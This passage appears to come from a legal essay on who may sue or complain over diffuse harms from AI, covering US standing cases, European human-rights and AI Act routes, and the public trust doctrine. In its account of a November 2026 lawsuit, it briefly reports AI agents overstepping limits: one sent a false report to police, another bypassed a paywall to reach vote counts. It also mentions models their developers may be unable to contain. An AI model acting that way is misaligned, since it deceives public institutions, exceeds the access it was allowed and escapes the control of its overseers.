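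The change was clear by *Lujan*. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting wildlife officials about projects abroad. Two of its members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened endangered animals, and meant to return but had no definite plans. The Court held that an intention to go back "some day" did not make their injury imminent. By the same standard, a programmer who may some day want a public answer has no injury, but one who has to repair a hospital's old software this month and can no longer find the documentation has a better claim.

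*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) made standing easier to establish in one respect. A company had repeatedly discharged more mercury into a South Carolina river than its permit allowed, but the trial judge found no proof of harm to the environment. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had to show harm to themselves, not to the river. They met this requirement because local people had stopped swimming and fishing there out of reasonable worry about the pollution.

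This reasoning could help people bring complaints about damage to institutional trust. Suppose someone stops using a public information service because she has good reason to think it is full of machine-written errors. She has changed her habits much as the swimmers did, and she would not have to prove how far the whole service had deteriorated. But the company in *Laidlaw* had a permit with a numerical limit, and most public information has no such limit on errors.

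Causation is difficult to prove for accumulative harms, because each contributor can say that its own share is too small to matter. The Environmental Protection Agency made this argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) to defend its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court answered that American transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and that slowing a harm counts as redress even if the harm continues. Massachusetts also had its own injury, because rising seas were taking land it owned.

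A state university could use the same reasoning if its free archive of worked solutions were losing contributors to several chatbots. It would have to prove its own loss, but not that one chatbot had caused all of it. A private archive might have a weaker case, because the Court said that Massachusetts deserved special consideration as a state.

*Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) is the most serious obstacle for anyone whose evidence is statistical. The Forest Service had exempted small projects after forest fires from the usual public notice and comment (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*). Environmental groups said this deprived them of their right to comment. The Court held by five votes to four that people cannot sue over the loss of a procedural right unless a concrete interest also suffers (passage quoted in JURIST, *Supreme Court limits standing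 of environmentalists to challenge regulations*, 2009).

The groups had hundreds of thousands of members, so some would almost certainly visit a forest that such a project had damaged. Justice Stephen Breyer thought a "realistic likelihood" of injury to a member should suffice. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, refused to accept a statistical probability, as a review in the online law journal Jotwell explains, and required the groups to identify a member and a place.

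In the October 2026 test of American chatbots, 5.9% of answers about voting logistics could have led a voter to miss a deadline or skip a required step. If 100 members of a voters' organisation each asked one such question, and the errors were independent, the probability that at least one member received a potentially harmful answer would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.059)^{100} \approx 0.998$$

Under *Summers*, the organisation would still have to identify a member who was harmed. It could ask members to save their conversations, but this would not work for persuasion, because a trial can show that a chatbot shifted votes but not whose votes they were. The best evidence of the harm is therefore statistical, which is the kind of evidence the Court rejected.

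### When the injury concerns information

*Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998) comes closest to recognising a shared interest in knowledge. Voters asked the commission to treat a lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. When the commission refused, the voters sued. The Court held that they had suffered an injury, because the law as they read it entitled them to information that would help them vote. Since the harm was concrete, it did not matter that every other voter lacked the same information.

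The equivalent for AI would be a law requiring developers to publish how many people ask their chatbots for voting advice and how often the answers are wrong. If a developer didn't publish these figures, a voter could sue for them. Without such a law, she has no claim to them. *Akins* also covers only withheld information, so it would not help a voter who has all the official figures but lives among neighbours whom chatbots have misled.

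*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limited who can sue under a statute. A credit agency had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to sue for damages because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not sue, even if the agency had broken the same law in their cases, because the false labels had stayed in its files. The harm must resemble one that courts have traditionally remedied. A false report sent to a lender, for example, resembles defamation. People who complain about missing information must also show that the lack of it affected them.

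A chatbot's tendency to give a wrong election date would therefore injure nobody until somebody asked it for the date. Even then, the wrong answer would not defame anyone. It would resemble misrepresentation, which is a traditional legal wrong, only if a voter relied on it. That voter would then have an individual injury, so she would not need to bring a complaint on behalf of the electorate.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about covid-19 and elections. The Court found no standing, because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials. Some plaintiffs also claimed they were injured as listeners because they could not hear other people's speech. The Court thought this theory would let any user sue over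 anybody's censorship, and required a specific connection between listener and speaker.

Both objections would apply to a reader who complained that AI-written articles had crowded out good journalism. She would have to name a reporter whose work she followed and show that the reporter lost the job because of the defendant's product rather than the publisher's own decisions. That would be hard even in a small town with one newspaper.

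Organisations have also tried to base standing on their own costs. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups opposed to abortion challenged relaxed rules on the drug mifepristone, and pointed to what they had spent on studying the drug and campaigning against it. The Court unanimously held that such spending does not give an organisation standing. It distinguished *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a property company's lies about vacant flats had directly disrupted a charity's housing advice service. A nonprofit that publishes reports on chatbot errors would be in the same position as the medical groups, but one that runs a telephone line for voters and spends its time correcting false deadlines from a chatbot would have a better chance.

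### A candidate's stake in a fair election

Everybody benefits from a fair election, so election disputes are a good test of whether one person can bring a shared interest to court. Illinois counts postal ballots that arrive up to two weeks after election day if they were postmarked or certified by that day. Michael Bost, a Republican congressman, sued the state's election board, arguing that this broke federal law. The lower courts held that he had no standing. He had won his last election with 75% of the vote, and he did not claim that the late ballots would mostly go against him. On 14 January 2026, in *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that he could sue.

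Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, reasoned that because candidates seek to represent the people, they have an interest in a process that reveals whom the people chose, as well as in winning at low cost. If a state settled an election by flipping a coin, or threw away a random tenth of the votes, it would harm both the favourite and the outsider. Roberts compared this to a 100-metre race that the organisers unexpectedly extend to 105 metres, which wrongs every runner, including the winner. Unlawful counting can also damage the winner's reputation by making the public doubt them.

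Voters also want an accurate count, but Roberts held that a candidate's interest "differs in kind" because the candidate is competing for the office. Candidates may therefore challenge the rules for counting votes in their own election without showing that the rules reduce their votes or cost them money. He also reasoned that if candidates had to show that a rule might defeat them, many could sue only just before or after the vote, when a court's intervention most undermines confidence, and judges would have to forecast elections.

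Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed that Bost could sue, but only because he would have to pay for people to watch the count for two more weeks. She reasoned that reasonable spending to avoid a substantial risk is an ordinary financial injury. She saw no need for a special rule, writing that "Elections are important, but so are many things in life." Roberts objected that, under her approach, a candidate who paid an observer a penny could sue but one who relied on volunteers could not.

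Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have dismissed the case. In her view, all voters share the interest in a fair process and are its "primary stakeholders". Bost could have used polls or past results to show a substantial risk of losing, but he had not alleged such a risk. She contrasted him with Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had choked until he passed out. In 1983 the Court refused to let Lyons seek an order against such chokeholds because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

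Jackson seems right that the majority changed the law. Lee notes in *Court holds that all candidates can challenge rules governing vote counting* that no justice openly supported the rule at the hearing, where Kagan said it was not enough "to walk in and say: Hi, I'm a candidate". Tokaji (2026), a law professor who welcomes the decision, concedes that it departs from precedent. He defends it as a special rule for elections, arguing that democracy works better when courts settle such disputes before anyone votes.

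A candidate who sues under *Bost* formally asserts only a private interest, but in practice a federal court can now consider voters' interest in a lawful count whenever a candidate shares their complaint. That is useful, but it doesn't make the candidate their representative. Bost chose which rule to challenge, could drop the case whenever he wanted, and sought to have officials reject ballots that some of those voters had mailed on time. Peter Jones's argument about equality also applies here, because if citizens hold the interest in self-government jointly, being able to sue doesn't give a candidate a larger share of it.

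The decision would not easily extend to AI. The majority confined it to rules that govern the counting of votes. A candidate whom chatbots never recommend has also lost a chance to compete for support, but she would be suing a company over its advice and have to identify a law the company had broken. She would do better to rely on a familiar injury, such as the money her campaign spent correcting false statements about her policies.

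Journalists, librarians and volunteer editors also have public roles that depend on the epistemic commons, but they should not expect their own special rule. Barrett lists earlier cases in which the Court refused to create one for legislators, taxpayers, doctors and animal enthusiasts.

### The case for strict standing

The Court's main justification for these limits is the separation of powers. Scalia set it out in a law review article in 1983, before he joined the Court, and later built much of it into *Lujan*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

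1. The Constitution lets federal judges decide cases and controversies. It does not ask them to supervise the government in general.
2. A dispute is a case only if the plaintiff has a personal stake that sets her apart from the public.
3. A grievance that everybody shares involves many competing interests. Elected politicians can weigh these in open debate, and voters can remove them if they do it badly.
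4. The Constitution gives the President, not private citizens, the task of ensuring that people in general obey the law.
5. If Congress let anyone sue without a personal injury, it would transfer that task to judges and litigants whom nobody elected.

It follows that federal courts must turn away a shared grievance even if nobody else can bring it.

The Constitution's wording gives the argument little support because, as Tokaji points out, it does not require an injury. In *Sierra Club* the Court itself wrote that Congress could decide who was a proper party to an otherwise suitable dispute. The argument that people can turn to elected politicians instead is more persuasive. People who object to a ski resort, for example, can vote for someone who will cancel it. But voting is a much weaker remedy when the damage is to how voters inform themselves, because misinformed voters may not know that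 there is anything to correct. Jackson described voters' interest in fair elections as existential, but still thought that complaints about it belonged with the elected branches unless someone had a particular injury.

The President's responsibility for enforcing the law matters most when someone asks a judge to direct a government agency. It is less obviously at stake when a private person sues a company, though the Court applied the same limits on standing to such a suit in *TransUnion*. Strict standing rules also have a practical advantage, even for supporters of oversight. If anyone could sue over damage to public knowledge, the first lawsuit might come from a wealthy company or a politician and target a newspaper.

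Legislatures can also define new injuries. In a separate opinion in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted that Congress could recognise injuries and chains of causation that courts had not recognised before, but said it must identify the injury and connect it to the people it allows to sue. The statute in that case let "any person" sue, but plaintiffs still had to show a concrete and imminent injury, according to Justia's summary of the ruling.

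The details of a statute therefore matter. A law that let any person sue over "harm to public knowledge" would probably fail as the one in *Lujan* did. A law could instead require chatbot companies to give registered voters their error rates on voting questions before each federal election, and let a voter sue if a company refused her request. This would resemble the disclosure law in *Akins*. The voter could explain how the missing figures would have helped her decide which sources to trust, and everybody would benefit if the figures were published.

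### Agencies, company bodies and state courts

These limits apply to federal courts, and other bodies can hear from anyone their own rules allow. Anyone who believes someone has broken federal campaign finance law may file a complaint with the Federal Election Commission, and listeners have been able to take part in the broadcasting regulator's proceedings since the 1960s. An AI company could let its complaints board hear from people who have never used its products, such as the research group with its yearly figures. But someone who complains to a federal agency and gets no answer usually needs standing to challenge the agency in federal court.

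State courts also set their own rules on who may sue, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and until 2004 anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public. Voters then approved a measure that requires private plaintiffs to have suffered an injury in fact and lost money or property because of the practice. Public prosecutors do not need such a loss. They sue on behalf of the people of California, as the state's Attorney General and several district attorneys did against a magazine subscription business.

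Organisations can still meet the requirement fairly easily. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' association said it had diverted at least 200 hours of staff time to deal with an insurer's policy. The Supreme Court of California held that this could count as a loss, provided that the practice threatens the organisation's existing mission and its costs are separate from those of the lawsuit. Staff time spent on helping members and on advocacy can qualify in California. In federal court, however, the money that the medical groups in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* spent on research and campaigning did not give them standing.

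Four nonprofits are now using this law against the AI industry. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they challenge five practices as unlawful:

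- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with a right the general public shares. They are asking for a court order rather than compensation, and Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that the order would bar further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. By 13 November no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled. The companies may well contest standing, in which case at least one of the groups will have to show a loss of its own.

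The case concerns catastrophic risk, not damage to public knowledge. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by describing cyberattacks, biological weapons and the possible death of everyone on Earth. Its opening pages also list incidents in which one AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. These incidents involve public institutions, but the complaint cites them as evidence that the companies cannot control their systems. Even a complete victory would not establish a right to a healthy epistemic commons.

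The suit may still help show who can sue. If the judge accepts staff time as a loss here, a nonprofit that diverts its staff to correcting chatbots' false voting deadlines could make a similar argument. It would also have to show that the wrong answers amounted to an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Volunteers who answer questions on a public website would find it harder to bring a suit at all, because they have no payroll and their unpaid hours are neither money nor property.

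## Who may bring a complaint in Europe

European law lets organisations complain more freely than American federal law does about harms that affect no one differently from the rest of the public. Several routes require no proof of personal injury. But most cover only particular subjects, such as the environment or consumer protection, and the route that covers AI most widely does not entitle the complainant to a decision.

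### The Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998, which the EU and nearly all European countries have joined, gives the public three rights in environmental matters. Suppose a company wants to build a large gas-fired power station to supply a data centre.

- Information. Anyone can ask a public authority what the power station would emit, without living nearby or giving a reason. If the authority refuses, she can have a court or another independent body review the refusal.
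- Participation. The authority must let the public comment while it can still change the plan, and must take the comments into account. Anyone can comment, but the authority has to notify only the "public concerned", meaning people whom the decision is likely to affect or who have an interest in it.
- Access to justice. To challenge the permit in court, a resident needs a sufficient interest or, in some countries, has to show that the permit impairs one of her rights. A broader provision, Article 9(3), covers any breach of national environmental law, including by private companies, but each country may set conditions on who can use it.

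A personal stake therefore matters most in court. Environmental organisations largely avoid this obstacle because the convention treats them as having an interest if they promote environmental protection and meet the requirements of national law. As Peters (2026) explains in *Collective Action in Human Rights Climate Claims*, the EU's Court of Justice has extended Article 9(3) to EU environmental law, so such organisations must be able to enforce that law in national courts. In 2022 the court held that Deutsche Umwelthilfe must be able to challenge the German authorities' approval of software that weakened emissions control in some Volkswagen diesel cars, without any individual having to show that the exhaust had made them ill.

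Although that case was about software, the law at issue protected air quality. An organisation worried about how software affects elections has no similar treaty to rely on.

### Why four Swiss women were not victims

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that one of 46 countries has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepts them only from people or organisations that claim to be victims of the violation. This rules out an actio popularis, a legal action that anyone may bring in the public interest, even if they are not personally affected.

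In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the court had to apply that rule to climate change, which affects everyone. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen is an association of more than 2,000 Swiss women whose average age is 73. In 2016 the association and four of its members asked the Swiss government to do more to reduce emissions, because heatwaves endangered their health. The Swiss courts dismissed the case, holding that climate change did not affect the four women enough personally. They did not examine whether the association could sue.

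The Strasbourg court saw a danger on either side. If it treated everyone whom climate change affects as a victim, almost anybody could use the courts to change general policy, which is mainly a task for elected politicians. If it accepted too few people, even obvious failures by a government might escape review, and those who will suffer most in future have little say in today's decisions. The court settled on an "especially high" threshold for individuals, who have to show two things:

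1. They are highly exposed to the effects of climate change, so that what the government does or fails to do has significant consequences for them.
2. There is a pressing need to protect them individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

All four women failed this test. The court accepted that heatwaves are particularly dangerous for older women and had affected these women's quality of life, but it did not think that belonging to a vulnerable group was enough. Three supplied medical records and described their difficulties in hot weather, but none of the three had shown a critical condition that she could not manage with the measures available in Switzerland or with reasonable precautions of her own. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heat.

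The second condition would be a serious obstacle to complaints about most diffuse harms. If the court applied it to elections, a complaint by a Dutch voter who could have compared a chatbot's advice with an established voting aid would probably fail, no matter how many other voters did not make that comparison.

### How the association qualified

The association succeeded where its members had failed. The court went on to find that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because it had not quantified its national limits on emissions. To bring a climate case, an association must meet three conditions:

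1. It is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there.
2. Its statutes commit it to defending the human rights of its members or of other affected people in the country. Protecting those rights against climate change may be its only purpose or one of several.
3. It is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people in the country who face specific threats or harm from climate change to their lives, health or well-being.

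The court also considers whether the association is non-profit, what it does, who belongs to it, how openly it is run, and whether hearing its case would serve the proper administration of justice. The court counted it in the association's favour that the four women had not had access to a Swiss court. The association did not have to show that any member would pass the test for individuals. In American federal courts, by contrast, an organisation that sues on behalf of its members has to identify a member with an injury of her own.

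The court set these conditions to avoid allowing an actio popularis. It drew on the Aarhus Convention but did not adopt that treaty's assumption that a properly established environmental organisation has an interest. It said it could not accept "an abstract complaint about a general deterioration of the living conditions of people". An association therefore cannot bring a complaint about the climate unless it represents people whose rights are at stake.

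The court may not have kept to this distinction. In *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, Sefkow-Werner (2025) points out that the court never identified the people whose rights Switzerland violated. The court had earlier made an exception to let an organisation act for Valentin Câmpeanu, an extremely vulnerable man who had died without relatives, but in that case it was clear who the victim was. She suggests that the court may have created a "second degree" of victim, someone whose rights climate change affects but who can assert them only through an association. Judge Tim Eicke, who dissented, called the majority's solution "the worst of both worlds". He argued that an exception for associations made sense only if no individual could ever qualify as a victim, and the court had left open the possibility that one might.

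Other critics think the court misunderstood what an actio popularis is. Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026) argues that the term covers complaints by people who claim no violation of their own rights, so the number of other people affected should not matter. The article suggests that the court's real concern was its workload, since it had 31,800 new applications to allocate to its judges in 2025.

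This criticism is persuasive, but it doesn't help with most diffuse harms. Damage to many people's health is a collective harm, and the Swiss association represented people whose individual harms were hard to prove. An association concerned about shared knowledge might have no individual harms to represent, and the judgment gives it no clear basis for bringing a complaint.

The judgment is more useful on causation. When Switzerland pointed to its small share of global emissions, the court answered that each state is responsible for its own share. Nobody has to prove that the harm would not have happened without the state's failure. It is enough that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. By the same reasoning, a government that failed to regulate chatbots could not excuse itself by saying that no single chatbot had caused a public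 question site to fail.

### The opposite result in Italy

In January 2025, in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, the court admitted complaints from individuals but rejected those from associations. The case concerned decades of illegal dumping and burning of hazardous waste in Campania, the region around Naples. The affected area covered 90 municipalities with about 2.9 million inhabitants. Residents complained that Italy had failed to protect their lives, and five local environmental associations joined the complaint.

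The residents did not have to prove that the pollution had caused their own illnesses. As Sefkow-Werner (2025) explains in *Individual vs. representative applications or environment vs. climate issues*, the court accepted general evidence that the pollution raised the risk of life-threatening disease, if a resident had lived in a municipality on the government's list of affected places. It then found that Italy had violated the right to life. The court rejected the associations' complaints because only human beings have lives and health to protect, and because the associations' members could complain for themselves, as some had done. It refused to apply its new rule for associations to a case that was "plainly not concerned with the issue of climate change".

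An official list is a practical way to spare people from having to prove individual harm. For example, an election authority could list the provinces where a chatbot gave wrong registration deadlines and let any voter registered there complain. But whoever draws up the list also decides who cannot complain. The Italian list was based partly on presumptions, yet the court rejected complaints from people who lived just outside the listed area, including some who said listed municipalities surrounded their own. Sefkow-Werner finds this especially troubling because the court also held that the authorities had failed to investigate properly how far the pollution reached.

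Judges Frédéric Krenc and Georgios Serghides criticised the distinction between climate and pollution. The waste in Campania had many sources, and its effects were widespread, long-lasting and hard to attribute, much like those of greenhouse gases. Dabrowska (2025), in *Victim or not?*, adds that the legal materials the court used to justify admitting the Swiss association concerned the environment in general. She works for ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation that intervened in both cases.

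The two results can be defended on pragmatic grounds, because in both cases somebody could bring the matter to court. Krenc agreed that the Italian associations should fail because the test for residents was lenient enough for them to complain themselves. The Swiss women faced a much stricter test, so they needed an association. However, individuals and associations tend to raise different problems. Sefkow-Werner notes that the residents complained about their illnesses, while the associations complained about the authorities' systematic failure. An overseer of shared interests needs to hear complaints about systematic failure even when individuals can complain about their own injuries.

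Later rulings have left associations' standing uncertain. In *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* (October 2025), the court gave standing to two organisations that challenged oil exploration licences, although Greenpeace Nordic, according to Verfassungsblog, is not structured as a membership association. The organisations lost because the court was satisfied with Norway's procedure for assessing climate effects.

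The court was less welcoming in *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025). Global 2000, an Austrian environmental organisation, said it represented the general public and asked for a ban on selling fossil fuels. It had official recognition in Austria, which requires at least 100 members and three years of environmental work. The court accepted that this recognition showed an environmental purpose, but not that the organisation defended human rights or represented affected people, because it had not submitted its statutes or details of its membership. The court did not decide whether Global 2000 could bring the complaint, and rejected it because the human rights convention does not give anyone a right to a particular measure. An organisation that wants to use this route should therefore write the defence of people's rights into its statutes and be ready to show whom it represents.

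Individuals have done worse. According to Columbia Law School's *The ECtHR's Climate Jurisprudence in 2025*, none had passed the court's climate test by early 2026, often because they supplied too little medical evidence or none. The case of Mr Müllner, an Austrian whose form of multiple sclerosis worsens in heat, was still pending in June 2026, when Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) described it as possibly the court's next major test.

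### Whether the reasoning reaches beyond climate

Eight days before the Italian judgment, Sefkow-Werner named environmental cases as the most obvious candidates for extending the rule on associations. The court refused to extend the rule even to pollution, so it is unlikely to extend it to harms from AI next.

Some of the court's reasons do apply to the loss of public knowledge, which has many causes, crosses borders, and may leave later generations worse off. But in court, governments did not dispute the scientific reports on climate change, and they had already promised in treaties to act on them. There is no comparable agreement about how far chatbots are damaging public knowledge, or what governments should do about it.

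A complaint must also allege a violation of a right that the convention protects. This requirement is easiest to meet for harms to self-government, because one of the convention's protocols requires free elections. An association of voters could argue that a state had failed to protect an election from misleading chatbots. It could not bring the case against the company that made them, because the court only hears cases against states. A programmer who can no longer find public answers would struggle to name any right that the state had violated.

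Associations can still complain when a state violates their own rights. Peters notes that the court has long treated environmental organisations as watchdogs and let them complain when they are refused information or access to a court. A group that monitors police software could use the same argument if officials unlawfully refused to release test results. The group would be defending its own right to information, but everyone could read the results.

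Relying on associations also has a political risk. Verfassungsblog warns that if a government restricts or dissolves them, people who cannot pass the strict test for individuals may be unable to bring a case before the court.

### Complaints under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires much less of complainants. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act. They need not have used the AI system or suffered any loss, but they must allege a breach. The fall in public answers to programming problems would not qualify on its own, because a chatbot can cause it without anyone breaking the Act.

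Complaints about some AI systems go to the AI Office. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The exceptions include systems in the Act's category for justice and democratic processes. That category covers AI systems designed to influence how people vote, so complaints about them would go to a national authority.

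The European Commission provides an online complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises. Complainants have to give their name and contact details, say in which country the problem occurred, and describe the alleged breach in detail. They can write in any official EU language. The tool does not accept complaints about breaches of other EU laws or of national laws.

It also excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. This is a serious gap for diffuse harms, because those articles include the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voter who believed that a developer had ignored the risk to elections could not use the tool to report it. She could still send her evidence to the AI Office, but only as information.

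A person who files a valid complaint receives a reference number and confidential treatment. The office tells her if the matter is outside its remit and may, with her consent, refer it to a national authority. Article 85 requires authorities to take complaints into account in their supervision, but doesn't entitle her to a reasoned decision. Data protection law is stricter, since someone who hears nothing about her complaint for three months can take the authority to court.

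Under Italian environmental law, a right to an answer can work without proof of personal harm. In 2011 the environmental association Legambiente and a private individual asked the environment ministry to act on pollution from a landfill in Campania. The ministry did not reply, and the following year a regional court ordered it to answer within ninety days, without telling it what to decide. The same right under the AI Act would require an authority to explain why it was not acting, but leave it free to set its own priorities.

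Only "downstream providers" can formally complain about the duties that the public tool excludes. These are companies and other organisations that build an AI system on a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that, under Article 89(2), such a provider must show that it qualifies, give reasons for its complaint, and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission then examines the complaint.

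These businesses have good technical knowledge of the models but little reason to complain about harm to society. They depend on the company they would be accusing, and PPC Land notes that the accused company can obtain access to the file. A nonprofit might make better use of the right to complain. The Act defines providers to include those who offer a system free of charge, so a voters' organisation that ran its own voting aid on a commercial model could plausibly qualify. It could then complain that the model's developer had never assessed the risk to elections.

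Employees and others with a professional connection to an AI company can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. In describing the tool, the Commission mentions violations that could endanger "public trust", as well as health and fundamental rights. An engineer who had seen internal tests of skewed voting advice could report them there if the company's conduct broke the Act.

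### Organisations that sue for consumers and data subjects

A complaint to an authority depends on the authority's willingness to act. Article 110 of the AI Act also lets some organisations go to court, by adding the Act to the laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive of 2020. Under this directive, an EU member state can authorise organisations, called qualified entities, to sue for the collective interests of consumers. A qualified entity can ask a court to stop a business from breaking any of the covered laws.

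To obtain such an injunction, the organisation does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything, or that the business acted intentionally or negligently. Consumers do not have to sign up to the case either. The AI Act, for example, requires developers to ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. If a company's chatbot posed as a human adviser, a consumer organisation could seek an injunction against the company before anyone had followed bad advice.

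The directive defines the collective interests of consumers to include their general interest, so an injunction comes close to protecting a diffuse interest. But the organisation still has to show a breach that harms or may harm consumers. It is unclear whether it could sue over a developer's failure to assess systemic risks. The directive lists the AI Act as a whole, which supports such a claim, but the developer could reply that the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce those duties.

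Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, similarly lets people whose data a company or authority processes ask a nonprofit to complain or sue for them. Member states may also let nonprofits act without such a request, though not to claim compensation. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that a German consumer federation could sue in this way without naming any affected person, because describing a category of identifiable people was enough.

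### People whom these routes miss

Many people with a stake in a shared good are neither consumers nor data subjects in the relevant sense. A consumer is someone acting outside her trade or profession, so a programmer looking for an answer at work is not one. A resident whom police facial recognition never scans is not a data subject of that system, and she is not a consumer either, because the police are not a business selling to her. When chatbots make an election unfair, a voter who never uses them is harmed, but not as a consumer.

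Software can also create groups that none of these categories describes well. Suppose a news app stops showing stories about the local council to people who read late at night on old phones, because such readers rarely open them. The readers don't know that the app has grouped them, and they wouldn't recognise anything they have in common. They may belong to the group one week and not the next. Each loses very little, but fewer people in the town now know what the council is doing, and this also affects residents who have never installed the app.

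Data protection law covers the app's use of information about an identifiable reader, but not a pattern the app has learned from anonymous data. If the app chose stories only by the time and the type of phone, without recording who was reading, the law might not apply to that choice either. European discrimination law covers grounds such as sex, ethnic origin and disability, but not owning an old phone.

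The Swiss women could form an association because they knew they were older women and that heat was dangerous for them, but readers who don't know they belong to a group cannot do the same. An existing organisation could speak for them if it discovered how the app selects stories, because it could then describe the group without finding its members. It would need access to that information before standing could help, and the Aarhus Convention gives the public access only to environmental information.

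All these people can complain under Article 85, but only if the conduct breaks the AI Act. The table compares Article 85 with the other routes.

| Route | Who may use it | Proof of harm needed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus Convention, request for information | Anyone | None | Environmental information, or a review of the refusal |
| Aarhus Convention, challenge in court | Environmental organisations that meet national requirements; individuals who meet national conditions | None for these organisations; individuals often need a personal interest | A court overturns an unlawful decision |
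| European Court of Human Rights, individual climate complaint | A person who claims to be a victim | High exposure and a pressing need for individual protection | A ruling that the state violated her rights |
| European Court of Human Rights, climate complaint by an association | An association that meets the three conditions | No individual victim, but it must represent people who face specific threats | A ruling that the state violated human rights |
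| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | None, but there must be grounds to suspect a breach | The authority takes the complaint into account and may investigate |
| AI Act, Article 89(2) | Downstream providers | None, but the complaint must give reasons for alleging a breach of the rules on general-purpose models | The Commission examines the complaint and may investigate |
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to an AI company | None, but the report must concern a potential breach | The AI Office may investigate |
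| Representative Actions Directive, injunction | Qualified entities | No loss or negligence, but the breach must harm or be able to harm consumers' collective interests | A court orders the business to stop |
| Data protection law, Article 80 | Nonprofits, at a person's request or, where national law allows, without one | An infringement of data subjects' rights | A decision by the authority or a court order; compensation only at a person's request and where national law allows |

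## Who has a duty to protect the shared good: the public trust doctrine

A complaint to an American court or a European authority depends on somebody coming forward. Under the public trust doctrine, the state already has a duty to look after resources such as navigable rivers, as a trustee manages property for other people. A court can then ask whether the state met that duty without first asking whom the damage hurt.

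### From the Chicago lakefront to Mono Lake

Suppose a woman leaves her house to a lawyer to manage for her two nieces. The house is the resource, the lawyer is the trustee and the nieces are the beneficiaries. He has a duty to keep the house in repair and use it for their benefit. If he gives it to his brother, the nieces can object even if neither planned to live there.

The US Supreme Court applied this structure to the shore of Lake Michigan in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). In 1869 the Illinois legislature had granted the railroad more than a thousand acres of land under the lake, next to Chicago. It revoked the grant four years later, but the railroad claimed it still owned the land. A majority of the justices ruled that the state held the lakebed in trust so that its people could sail, trade and fish there. The state could give up parts of the lakebed only if this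 served the public and did not substantially damage the public's interest in the rest. The legislature could therefore revoke the grant, and the state did not have to show that the grant had harmed any particular person.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *The Public Trust in Data* (2022), reads the case as a response to two dangers: a company strong enough to take over a common resource and a legislature weak enough to let it. A historical study that Huq cites concludes that the surviving record probably suggests the railroad bribed someone but does not prove it.

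For decades afterwards, lawyers used the doctrine mainly for water and the land beneath it. Law professor Joseph Sax changed that with *The Public Trust Doctrine in Natural Resource Law* (Sax, 1970), which set out three limits that people often attach to property in public trust. The property must stay open to the general public, the state may not sell it even at a fair price, and the state must maintain it for particular kinds of use. Under the second limit, a city could not sell its only public archive to a chatbot company just because the offer was generous.

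Sax wanted judges to be suspicious when officials moved a resource from the many to the few, and to send such decisions back to a body that had to defend them in public. He did not want judges to manage lakes and parks themselves. He called the doctrine "a name courts give to their concerns about the insufficiencies of the democratic process". According to *Joseph Sax and the Idea of the Public Trust* (Rose, 2003), Sax increasingly worried that governments were too influenced by interest groups to manage large, diffuse resources well. Diffuse harms from AI raise the same worry, since a company with a lot to gain will lobby harder than millions of people who each lose a little.

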